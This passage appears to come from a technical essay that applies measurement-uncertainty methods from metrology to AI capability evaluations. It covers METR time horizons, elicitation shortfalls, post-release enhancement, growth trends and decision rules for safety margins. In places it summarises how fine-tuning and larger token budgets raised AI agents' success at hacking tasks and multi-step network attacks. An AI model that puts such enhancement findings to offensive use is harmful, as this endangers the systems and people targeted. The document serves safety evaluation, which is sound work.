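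The figure may be too small on the upper side, which is the side that matters for safety. METR gave the horizon only as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 0.9 doublings below 16 hours to 1.8 doublings above it. Treating the upper half alone as half of a normal distribution would give a standard uncertainty of about 0.9 doublings. METR also warns that the task suite it used gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, where much of the interval lies.

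METR's interval covers the choice of task families, tasks and attempts, because those are what METR redraws to compute it. It does not cover the harness or the grading. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty and says it often amounts to a factor of two in both directions.

More tasks help, as the formula predicts. In January, METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the human times for the others. In a January post on the limits of the method, a lead researcher at METR (2026) wrote that many people overstate the precision of METR's measurements.

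### When the error is in the analysis

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised its time horizons for recent models, although the data were sound. METR plots a model's success rate against task length on a logarithmic scale and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The fitting program chooses the curve's two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the steepness, to make the observed results as probable as possible.

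Until the correction, the program also penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization that statisticians use to keep a fit from following noise too closely. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50 percent only beyond most of the data, and a shallower curve reaches it at a longer task length. Removing the penalty reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or about 0.3 doublings.

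More testing could not have revealed this error, because METR would have fitted the new data in the same way. METR's interval could not account for it either, because the redrawn data sets all went through the same program. An evaluator can look for such errors in the measurement model by analysing the same data in several reasonable ways.

METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizons from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5. Treating that range as a rectangular distribution gives a standard uncertainty of 0.17 doublings. If this is independent of the statistical uncertainty of 0.69 doublings, combining the two would raise the total only to 0.71.

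METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved on its real results, but its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50 percent success at a longer task length. A model could therefore appear more capable by this measure because it had made careless mistakes.

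Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts by people are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include some that are really shorter, so this noise tends to raise the horizons of the strongest models. METR roughly estimates the effect at 30 percent but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

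Under the GUM's rules, METR's estimate would become a downward correction of about half a doubling, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.4 doublings if every value in the range were equally likely on the log scale. A developer that leaves out this correction will overstate its model's capability, which errs on the side of caution. A developer that made all the downward corrections but none of the upward ones would end up with too small a margin.

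### Fifty failures in a row

A model may fail every attempt at a dangerous task. Fifty identical results have no scatter, so the usual Type A formula gives a standard uncertainty of zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of 50 failures. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

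p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 50 attempts, the bound is 5.8 percent. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, the best estimate afterwards is about 1.9 percent, with a standard uncertainty of about the same size.

A model whose success rate is below the 6 percent bound could still be dangerous. If its true success rate were 1 percent, it would have about a 61 percent chance of failing all 50 attempts, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

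The problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. Kaur calculates how often a model would pass a test without producing any harmful output. The table uses AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests.

| True rate of harmful output | Chance of no harmful output in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | about 3,000 |
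| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

Clean results are good evidence about common harms. When Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 percent with one of half a percent, 520 clean results are about 1.4 times as strong evidence as a single harmful output. If the rates are below about 1.3 in 1,000, a single harmful output is stronger evidence than the 520 clean results. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit and concludes that no ordinary benchmark can provide much evidence of safety from harms rarer than a certain rate.

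These figures also assume independent trials. If an evaluator runs ten tasks five times each and the runs of each task always agree, the 50 failures count as only ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 6 percent to 26. Public benchmarks have a similar weakness because many of their prompts share templates. By Kaur's formula, groups of ten prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 would make AdvBench's 520 prompts equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

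Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Under Kaur's illustrative rates, an expert who probes a model for days would find a dangerous behaviour in nine out of ten models that have a serious problem and in one out of ten that don't. If the expert finds nothing, the odds that the model has the problem fall by a factor of nine, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

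To find out how often such a campaign succeeds, evaluators need to try it on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate on them. Without that rate, nobody can tell how strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model lacks the capability.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, however many prompts the test contains. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

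Failures also provide almost no evidence about whether another elicitation method could get the model to produce the dangerous output, because a model that has the ability but rarely shows it would fail nearly as often as one that lacks it. But a single success that testers can reproduce nearly settles the question.

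## How should weak elicitation, later enhancement and capability growth be entered?

Repeating a test improves the estimate of h, the horizon measured today, but does little for the other terms of the equation: the elicitation shortfall E, the post-release enhancement P, and the growth r × Δt before the next assessment. A developer has to estimate these from other evidence, and the GUM has a rule for where such estimates belong in a budget.

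### Correct first, then count the doubt

JCGM assumes that a measurer has corrected a result for every known effect that matters. The uncertainty of each correction then goes into the budget, as it did for the bends in Bell's string. Some people skip the correction and widen the stated uncertainty instead, which JCGM says "should be avoided".

Suppose testers measure a time horizon of two hours and believe weak elicitation has halved it, with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 doublings. The corrected horizon is four hours, and a coverage factor of 2 gives a range of 2.6 to 6.1 hours. If the testers instead widened the uncertainty without correcting the estimate, they would report two hours, give or take 1.6 doublings, or 40 minutes to 6.1 hours. The top of the range is the same, but the best estimate is half what the testers believe, and the range includes horizons they have good reason to rule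 out.

The mistake is larger when several effects are combined, because the GUM adds the squares of the uncertainties and takes the square root. Three known effects of one doubling each raise the horizon by three doublings, a factor of eight. If they were entered as ranges of one doubling either way, they would combine to 1.7 doublings, a factor of 3.3. Adding squares suits errors that may cancel, but these effects cannot cancel because they all raise the horizon.

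JCGM makes an exception where correcting each value separately would cost too much. If a temperature sensor needs a different correction at every temperature but its user wants one figure for the whole range, the user can apply the average correction everywhere and enter the spread of the individual corrections as a further uncertainty. A developer that wanted a single shortfall for all its tests could do the same. If the shortfall were 0.2 doublings for software, 0.8 for cyberattacks and 1.4 for AI research, the correction would be 0.8 doublings and the spread would add an entry of 0.5. The developer would also have to state clearly that the correction is an average, since it would be 0.6 doublings too small for AI research.

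### Weak elicitation only lowers a score

Poor elicitation can make a model look less able than it is, but never more able, so the shortfall, like the chemist's excess reagent, is always zero or more. Leaked questions and cheating can raise a score, but they need separate entries. If a developer knows only that the shortfall lies between zero and one doubling, the GUM's rectangular distribution gives a correction of 0.5 doublings and a standard uncertainty of 0.29 doublings. If small shortfalls seem more likely than large ones, JCGM offers half of a normal distribution, with its peak at zero. The correction is then 0.8 times the standard deviation of the full normal distribution, and the standard uncertainty is 0.6 times that standard deviation.

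The correction has most of the effect on a margin. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview implied a standard uncertainty of about 0.69 doublings. Combining that with 0.29 gives 0.75, which at a coverage factor of 2 extends the interval by only 0.12 doublings on each side, whereas the correction moves the whole interval up by 0.5 doublings.

To estimate the shortfall, a developer has to convert gains in success rate into doublings of task length. The conversions below assume that a model's success rate near its horizon falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. A developer should replace that figure with the slope of its own model's curve.

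The evidence on harnesses suggests a small shortfall, at least for software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default harnesses with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. One of the defaults, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5 did no better than the defaults. In the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one commenter claims that coding products are much better than the model alone. Another replies that Claude 4 Opus scored 67 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, with only a command line, against 74 percent with a fuller harness. That seven-point difference would be about 0.7 doublings.

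Fine-tuning and similar changes can do more. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), researchers improved an agent's performance on hacking tasks by 40 percent with eight hours of GPU time costing less than $36. A gain of that size would raise a 30 percent success rate to 42 percent, or about 1.2 doublings. The methods relied on the agent improving itself, so an attacker would not need much expertise. The researchers consider these methods only a sample of what attackers could try, since they left out web browsing and human refinement of the opening instructions. But hacking tasks usually come with an automatic check of success, which makes self-improvement easier, so the gain may be smaller in fields without one.

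The amount of computation matters most. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran advanced models with large budgets of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic work and healthcare. It found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically understate what models can do, especially newer models. In another experiment, AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no levelling off, and required no technical skill from the operator. A gain of 59 percent would raise a success rate of 30 percent to 48 percent, or 1.8 doublings.

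A developer can reduce this part of the shortfall by testing with a larger token budget. However, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate, so each successive gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the success rates precisely. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have kept improving with a larger budget.

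Larger token budgets also bring models closer to the maximum score on a test. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one AISI suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a reliable time horizon. Until evaluators have harder tasks, they may have to either report a time horizon they know is too low or report none.

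A developer might test a model on software tasks with a good harness and as many tokens as its specified attacker could buy, but do no fine-tuning. The remaining evidence is the 1.2 doublings from the hacking experiment and between 0 and 0.7 doublings from a better harness. Limits of 0 and 1.5 doublings would be reasonable, which gives a correction of 0.75 doublings and a standard uncertainty of 0.43.

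### An allowance with an expiry date

Even if the horizon measured today is exactly right, it may be wrong in six months. Accounting for later enhancement and growth means forecasting a quantity that changes. The closest concept in metrology is drift, the slow change in an instrument since its last calibration.

The manufacturer of the digital voltmeter in JCGM's example allowed for drift by limiting how long its specification applied. The specification that produced the Type B entry of 8.7 microvolts covered the period "between one and two years after the instrument is calibrated". The voltmeter had been calibrated 20 months earlier, so the specification applied. At 25 months, the user would have needed a new calibration or other evidence.

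A developer could attach the same kind of limit to a capability margin. It would state that the allowances cover six months from the test date, and after that it would stop relying on the result until it had tested again. A developer that wanted to wait nine months would have to enter nine months of growth in advance.

Capability growth differs from a voltmeter's drift in three ways. A voltmeter can drift in either direction, so JCGM takes the best correction to be zero and the whole entry is uncertainty. Capability is expected to rise, so most of a growth allowance is a correction. Drift is also a fault in the voltmeter, and the voltage it measures stays the same, whereas AI capability is itself the measured quantity, and people are working to change it. Finally, a manufacturer can recalibrate many voltmeters of one design to see how far they have drifted after two years, but the successor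 to an AI model is a new design.

AI tests can also drift, for example when evaluators replace their tasks. JCGM recommends check standards, which are stable objects that a laboratory measures repeatedly to confirm that its procedure has not changed. Older AI models can serve this purpose. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that changing the pool of tasks slightly changes the quantity being estimated. METR re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks, and most results fell within the earlier intervals. Without these re-estimates, some apparent growth between old and new models might have come from the change in the test.

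### What people add after release

The shortfall and later enhancement overlap unless a developer separates them by date. Anything the specified attacker could do on the day of the test belongs under E, even if nobody has done it yet. P covers only what becomes possible afterwards, such as a new tool, a newly published prompting method or cheaper computation.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed published techniques, such as tool use and better prompting, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. For most techniques it was more than a fivefold increase. Measured this way, a single technique could have used up most of Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. The figures are now out of date, and converting them to doublings of a time horizon would require knowing how the horizon rises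 with training computation.

METR's experiments on GPT-4 found less room for later improvement. PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4*, a machine-written summary, reports that OpenAI's own post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's further changes to prompts and tools brought smaller gains that were not statistically significant. This suggests that a model's abilities may be hard to increase dramatically once its developer has trained it well. The size of OpenAI's gain also means that a developer testing a model before post-training could greatly underestimate its later abilities.

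Computation may be the most predictable source of later gains, because the same money tends to buy more tokens over time. If a tenfold token budget improves results by up to 59 percent, and each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, then each doubling adds up to about 18 percent of the starting score. If prices fell far enough in six months for an attacker to afford four times as many tokens, a success rate of 30 percent would rise to at most 41 percent, which is equivalent to about one doubling of the horizon. Limits of zero and one doubling give P a best estimate of 0.5 and a standard uncertainty of 0.29.

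A developer could replace much of this guesswork by retesting a model it released six months ago with today's tools and prices, then comparing the result with the model's horizon at release. The difference is a direct measurement of six months of P for that model. Repeating the experiment with several models would show how much P varies, which would make part of the entry a Type A evaluation.

### How fast horizons grow

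Growth has the most data of the three. It also has the widest disagreement, as the number of doublings in six months shows.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in six months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, all models since 2019 | 196 days | 0.9 |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 0.8 |
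| AISI, cyber, later estimate, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 1.3 |
| AISI, recent models, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 days | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| AISI, recent models, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 days | 3.7 to 4.6 |

By the slowest of these estimates, six months of growth multiplies the horizon by 1.7. By the fastest it multiplies it by 24.

Part of the disagreement is about which period to use. METR's three figures come from one series of models, and the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. METR published them before its March 2026 curve-fitting correction, which lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026), so the 89-day doubling time should be a few days longer. AISI halved its doubling-time estimate for cyber tasks within months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend as well,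 and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

The token budget explains much of the rest. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* is the source for the last two rows of the table and reports AISI's conclusion that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget the evaluator picks. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

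If we take the middle of each rate's range, horizons double twice in 90 days at the large token budget and 1.1 times at the small one. The shortfall from using the small budget therefore grows by nearly a doubling every three months, so a correction calculated on last year's models would be far too small for this year's.

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* calculates that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

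For a software horizon, growth over six months can be entered with limits of one and three doublings. The lower limit roughly matches METR's full series, and the upper limit covers AISI's recent models at 2.5 million tokens. The midpoint, two doublings, is close to METR's rate since 2024, and the standard uncertainty is 1/√3, or 0.58 doublings. Retesting every three months would halve the midpoint to 1.0 and the standard uncertainty to 0.29, so a developer can shrink this entry by testing more often, even if it learns nothing new about the growth rate.

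The limits leave out the rows with the fastest growth. A developer that measured h with 50 million tokens and worried about cyberattacks would have to use the rate for that token budget, and its six-month growth allowance would be around four doublings.

### Counting the same gain twice

JCGM's warning against counting the same uncertainty twice also applies to corrections. Double counting is especially likely in an AI budget because its growth rate comes from a trend.

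Evaluators normally test each new model with the tools available at the time, so a trend fitted to the results includes improvements in harnesses, prompts and token budgets as well as in the models. If a developer takes two doublings of growth from such a trend and adds 0.5 for later enhancement, it may count some of the improvements in tools twice. This error makes the margin too wide. A developer that regularly finds its margins too wide may start to discount them, and nobody could tell which entry to correct.

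The cleanest solution is to hold the tools fixed when measuring growth. In AISI's experiment with simulated networks, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with the budget held at 10 million tokens. The fixed budget let AISI separate the gain due to better models from the gain due to more computation. A developer with a growth rate measured this way can add the whole of P.

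A developer that has only the mixed trend has to estimate the overlap. If the trend seems equally likely to include any share of P, from none to all, then on average half of P remains to be added. The entry falls from 0.5 to 0.25 doublings, with a standard uncertainty of 0.22.

| Entry, for a software horizon over six months | Best estimate (doublings) | Standard uncertainty (doublings) | Basis |
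|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall | 0.75 | 0.43 | Limits of 0 and 1.5, from harness and fine-tuning experiments |
| Post-release enhancement | 0.25 | 0.22 | Limits of 0 and 1, less an unknown overlap with growth |
| Growth | 2.0 | 0.58 | Limits of 1 and 3, from published trends |

The shortfall and the enhancement entry also depend on the same assumed slope of 10 points per doubling. If the true slope were 15 points, both upper limits should be a third lower. As with the ten resistors that shared one standard, the remedy is to give the slope its own line in the budget. A developer could measure the slope from tests it has already run.

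### Are the figures reliable enough to write down?

A metrologist could fairly object that these are hardly Type B evaluations. JCGM expects such an evaluation to rest on "comparatively reliable information", and an AI developer has a few years of earlier results but no certificates, specifications or handbooks. The limit for the shortfall depends on one hacking experiment, an argument posted on a forum and an assumed slope. The limit for enhancement depends on an invented fall in prices. Experts also tend to set such ranges too narrow, even in metrology.

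The GUM makes some provision for poor information. When a value taken from elsewhere has no stated uncertainty, JCGM tells the measurer to judge the uncertainty's likely size from the nature of the quantity, the reliability of the source and the uncertainties usually obtained for such quantities. The GUM also states that a measurement method may have an uncertainty of its own, because other methods, some of them unknown, might give systematically different results. Often the only evidence for this component is general knowledge of the physical world. JCGM calls it perhaps the hardest component to evaluate, but still expects the measurer to evaluate it.

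A developer that refuses to write down such figures still relies on them. For example, a developer might keep its models a factor of four below a threshold and test every six months. A factor of four is two doublings, and at METR's rate since 2024, growth alone would use up that margin between tests. The developer is in effect assuming that its elicitation is perfect, that nobody will improve the model after release, and that growth will not speed up. It might have good reasons for expecting slower growth, but outsiders cannot examine them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues similarly that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that others then find it hard to scrutinise.

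The objection does limit what the figures can support. They can't justify a choice between a margin of eight and a margin of ten, and the 0.43 in the table is not a measured quantity. They can show that growth is the largest entry, and that an experiment on the shortfall is worth doing before more repeat runs. All three entries rest on limits alone, so JCGM advises getting more data if any of them dominates the total.

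Writing the figures down also lets others check them and show that they are wrong. JCGM suggests that measurers ask whether they have given enough information for someone to update the result when new data arrive. New data would test the growth entry first. METR did a similar check informally. It had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, and when it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found an improvement in line with the trend. With limits of one and three doublings on record, a developer could make the same check with numbers. If its next model's horizon had risen by four doublings in six months, the limits were wrong, and every other margin that used them would need recalculating.

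## What would a complete AI budget look like, and how would it set a margin?

A developer with an entry for every term in the equation can combine them as Bell combined hers. The example below does this for an invented model with a measured time horizon of two hours. The developer's capability threshold is 40 hours, and it wants to know whether the model's strongest version will stay below that until the next assessment, in about four months. All the inputs are illustrative round numbers, and some differ from the estimates in the previous section.

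### Combining the entries

The measurand is H, the time horizon of the strongest version in use just before the next assessment, and the measurement model is the one in doublings:

log2 H = log2 h + E + P + r × Δt

The measured horizon h of two hours is one doubling above one hour. Its standard uncertainty is 0.5 doublings, a little less than the 0.69 implied by METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The developer believes the elicitation shortfall E lies between zero and two doublings and post-release enhancement P will lie between zero and 1.5. It has no reason to favour any value in either range, so it uses rectangular distributions, with the midpoints as corrections. It puts the growth rate r at 0.25 doublings a month, or one doubling every four months, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. Δt is four months, with a standard uncertainty of half a month because the next assessment could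 come early or late.

| Entry | Best estimate | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (doublings) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon, log2 h | 1 doubling (2 hours) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 30% |
| Elicitation shortfall, E | 1 doubling | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 | 40% |
| Post-release enhancement, P | 0.75 doublings | 0.433 | 1 | 0.433 | 23% |
| Growth rate, r | 0.25 doublings a month | 0.05 | 4 months | 0.200 | 5% |
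| Time to next assessment, Δt | 4 months | 0.5 | 0.25 doublings a month | 0.125 | 2% |
| **Combined** | **3.75 doublings (13.5 hours)** | | | **0.909** | |

The sensitivity coefficient of r is Δt, which is four months here. The coefficient of Δt is 0.25 because each month of delay adds a quarter of a doubling. The best estimate is 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.75 doublings above one hour, or 13.5 hours. A model that scored two hours is therefore likely to have a successor, or an enhanced version of itself, with a horizon nearly seven times as long.

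If the entries are independent, the squares of the contributions add up to 0.826, and the square root is 0.909. Only the upper side of the range matters here, because the developer has no safety concern about a horizon shorter than expected. For a normal distribution, 95 percent of the probability lies below the best estimate plus 1.645 standard uncertainties, so the one-sided upper value is

3.75 + 1.645 × 0.909 = 5.25 doublings, or about 38 hours

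That is below the threshold. The chance that H exceeds 40 hours is about 4 percent. Calculating the distribution of the sum without assuming it is normal also gives 38 hours, so the two rectangular entries make little difference at this level of confidence.

### How firm is 38 hours?

The upper value is less than a tenth of a doubling below the threshold, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the verdict. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the best estimate at 13.5 hours.

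| Assumption changed | One-sided 95% upper value | Below 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 hours | Yes |
| Type B uncertainties reliable only to within half their value | 43 hours | No |
| E, P and r fully correlated | 60 hours | No |
| Shortfall has no upper limit (exponential distribution) | 64 hours | No |

The second row uses the GUM's rule for thin evidence, which assigns two degrees of freedom to every entry except the measured horizon. The total then has about nine degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.83.

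In the third row, the errors in E, P and r share a cause. If the developer's staff have fallen behind the best methods for getting work out of AI agents, they would probably underestimate how much their tests missed, how much later tools will add, and how quickly horizons are growing. If these errors are fully correlated, their contributions add directly, giving 0.577 + 0.433 + 0.200 = 1.210. Combining that with the two independent entries gives a standard uncertainty of 1.316 and an upper value of about 60 hours.

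Full correlation is an extreme case, but a correlation of about 0.1 between each pair of the three entries would put the upper value at 40 hours. Nobody could distinguish 0.1 from zero using the handful of models that a developer has studied. If a developer assumes independence because it has no evidence of correlation, that assumption decides the result.

The last row changes the shape of one distribution. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger they can detect. The evaluator reports the highest level the AI system demonstrated, which is a lower bound on what it can do. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, their formula implies that the shortfall between the reported level and the system's true level follows an exponential distribution. Small shortfalls are the most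 likely, but any size is possible, and the standard deviation equals the mean.

With a mean of one doubling, as before, the upper value is 64 hours. This example assumes constant sensitivity, and its model describes the highest level reached, whereas a time horizon is the level at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The exponential distribution is still a reasonable alternative to a rectangular one, because the two-doubling limit on E was also a judgement.

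### Limits for true values and limits for measured ones

None of these upper values is a safety margin. In the GUM's 2008 text, JCGM warns that evaluating uncertainty "should not be confused with assigning a safety limit to some quantity". To decide whether an action is safe, the developer also needs a rule for comparing results with the threshold and a level of risk that it will tolerate.

JCGM 106, the 2012 part of the GUM suite, covers such rules. A tolerance limit is a bound on the true value of a property, such as the 5.03 metres for Bell's string or the 40 hours here. An acceptance limit is a bound on the measured value, and the guard band is the gap between the two limits. The guard band covers only the uncertainty that remains after correction, so the corrections are added to it.

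Any rule can wrongly accept an item that is outside the limit (false acceptance) or wrongly reject one that is inside it (false rejection). Metrologists call the probability of the first the consumer's risk and the probability of the second the producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms. For an AI developer, false acceptance means leaving a model without the stronger safeguards it needs, and false rejection means paying for safeguards, or delaying a release, when the model was below the threshold.

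JCGM gives the example of a factory where about 90 of every 100 resistors are within the required 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. The factory measures each one with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and accepts only those that measure within 0.18 ohms of 1,500, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 ohms on each side. Of every 100 resistors, it accepts 84 on average, one of them bad, and rejects 16, seven of them good. A wider guard band would reject more bad resistors but also more good ones.

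A factory can work this out because it has measured a large sample of its resistors with a much better instrument and knows how they vary. An AI developer makes only a few models and has no better instrument to check them with. The developer can still calculate the risk for a particular model, which JCGM calls the specific risk, from the budget alone.

The factory's risk also depends on how often it makes resistors close to the limit. JCGM notes that a process that rarely produces borderline items has few chances to cause a wrong decision. AI models become more capable from one generation to the next, so each developer will sooner or later have a model close to any threshold it has set. A rule's good record on models far below the threshold is weak evidence that it will work on models near it.

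### How accredited laboratories state their rules

The standard ISO/IEC 17025 regulates statements such as "pass" or "in tolerance" from accredited testing and calibration laboratories, whose competence has been independently checked. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, sets out the requirements. Before the work starts, the laboratory and the customer must define the specification and agree on the decision rule, unless the specification already contains one. The laboratory must document the rule and its level of risk, including the risks of false acceptance and false rejection and the statistical assumptions. Its report must identify which results the statement covers, which specification they meet or fail, and which rule the laboratory applied.

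ILAC expects agreement before measurement because the same result can pass under one guard band and fail under a wider one. In the AI example, the invented model passes with a multiplier of 1.645, which gives an upper value of 38 hours, but fails with the common multiplier of 2, which gives 47 hours. A developer that chose its multiplier after seeing the score could justify either decision.

Some laboratories use decision rules that leave no guard band. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, uses simple acceptance, which compares the measured result directly with the limit. It tells customers that the risk of a wrong decision can be as high as 50 percent for a result at the limit. Simple acceptance can be suitable when the uncertainty is small. JCGM describes a rule from legal metrology that lets an instrument pass on its measured error alone only if the expanded uncertainty is at most a third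 of the permitted error. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body, includes rules that pass an item only if the probability of false acceptance is below a stated maximum, and an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty.

A rule can also have more than two outcomes. ILAC describes one with four: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A result inside the limit but within the guard band is a conditional pass, and a result outside the limit by less than the guard band's width is a conditional fail. An AI developer could attach an action to each outcome. A conditional pass might require an earlier retest, and a conditional fail might require the stronger safeguards until better evidence is available.

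Kiwa, another testing company, adds no guard band when a standard test method already has one built into its limit. AI developers would need a similar exception. A company that deliberately sets its threshold well below the capability it fears has already included a margin. Adding a full guard band would count the same caution twice, unless the company can say how much of that margin was for measurement error.

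### The highest score that passes

The developer can now work backwards from the threshold to the highest measured horizon it should accept. Forty hours is 5.32 doublings above one hour. The corrections are 1 doubling for weak elicitation, 0.75 for later enhancement and 1 for growth, or 2.75 in total. If the developer tolerates a 5 percent chance of false acceptance, the guard band is 1.645 × 0.909, or 1.50 doublings.

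5.32 − 2.75 − 1.50 = 1.08 doublings, or about 2.1 hours

The capability margin is the distance from the acceptance limit of 2.1 hours to 40 hours, which is 4.25 doublings or a factor of 19. The corrections account for a factor of 6.7 and the guard band for a factor of 2.8. If E, P and r are fully correlated, the guard band grows to 2.16 doublings and the acceptance limit falls to 1.3 hours, which makes the margin about 4.9 doublings. The measured horizon of two hours is below the 2.1-hour limit but above the 1.3-hour limit.

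The same budget supports very different limits under other decision rules.

| Decision rule | Highest measured horizon that passes | Chance that a model at that limit has H above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw score with the threshold | 40 hours | 99.9% |
| Correct the score, then use simple acceptance | 5.9 hours | 50% |
| Correct, with a guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties | 2.1 hours | 5% |
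| Correct, with a guard band of 2 standard uncertainties | 1.7 hours | 2.3% |
| Correct, and reject only on clear evidence | 17 hours | 95% |

The fourth row uses the default guard band in ISO 14253-1, which JCGM cites. The last row shows guarded rejection, in which the acceptance limit lies outside the tolerance limit. In JCGM's example, police use a radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2 percent to enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

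Guarded rejection suits cases where a wrong accusation is the worse mistake. Applied to AI, it would protect the developer from unnecessary safeguards. The limits of 2.1 and 17 hours come from the same evidence at the same level of confidence, but differ by a factor of eight because they place the burden of proof on different sides. A developer that says it will act once there is clear evidence of a dangerous capability has chosen the higher limit.

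The calculation assumes that the standard uncertainty stays at 0.909 for any measured horizon near the limit. This is reasonable over a short range on the log scale, but not where a test suite has few hard tasks left. The calculation also treats the 40-hour threshold as exact, as JCGM does with its limits. If a developer wanted its margin to cover error in the threshold too, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 doublings, it would have to lower the acceptance limit to 1.8 hours.

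### What better data would buy

The budget shows the developer how far each improvement would raise the acceptance limit. The table treats the entries as independent and keeps the best estimates fixed, except in the last row, where a shorter interval halves the growth correction.

| Improvement | Guard band (doublings) | Highest measured horizon that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2.1 hours |
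| Halve the uncertainty of the shortfall | 1.25 | 2.5 hours |
| Halve the uncertainty of the measured horizon | 1.31 | 2.4 hours |
| Halve the uncertainty of later enhancement | 1.36 | 2.3 hours |
| Halve the uncertainty of the growth rate | 1.47 | 2.1 hours |
| Retest after two months instead of four | 1.47 | 3.0 hours |

The shortfall and the measured horizon together account for about 70 percent of the variance, so an experiment on either would help far more than better forecasts of growth. If the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty in the measured horizon, halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many independent tasks. Testing more often would reduce the margin most, although growth accounts for only 5 percent of the variance. A shorter interval hardly affects the guard band but removes half a doubling from the corrections.

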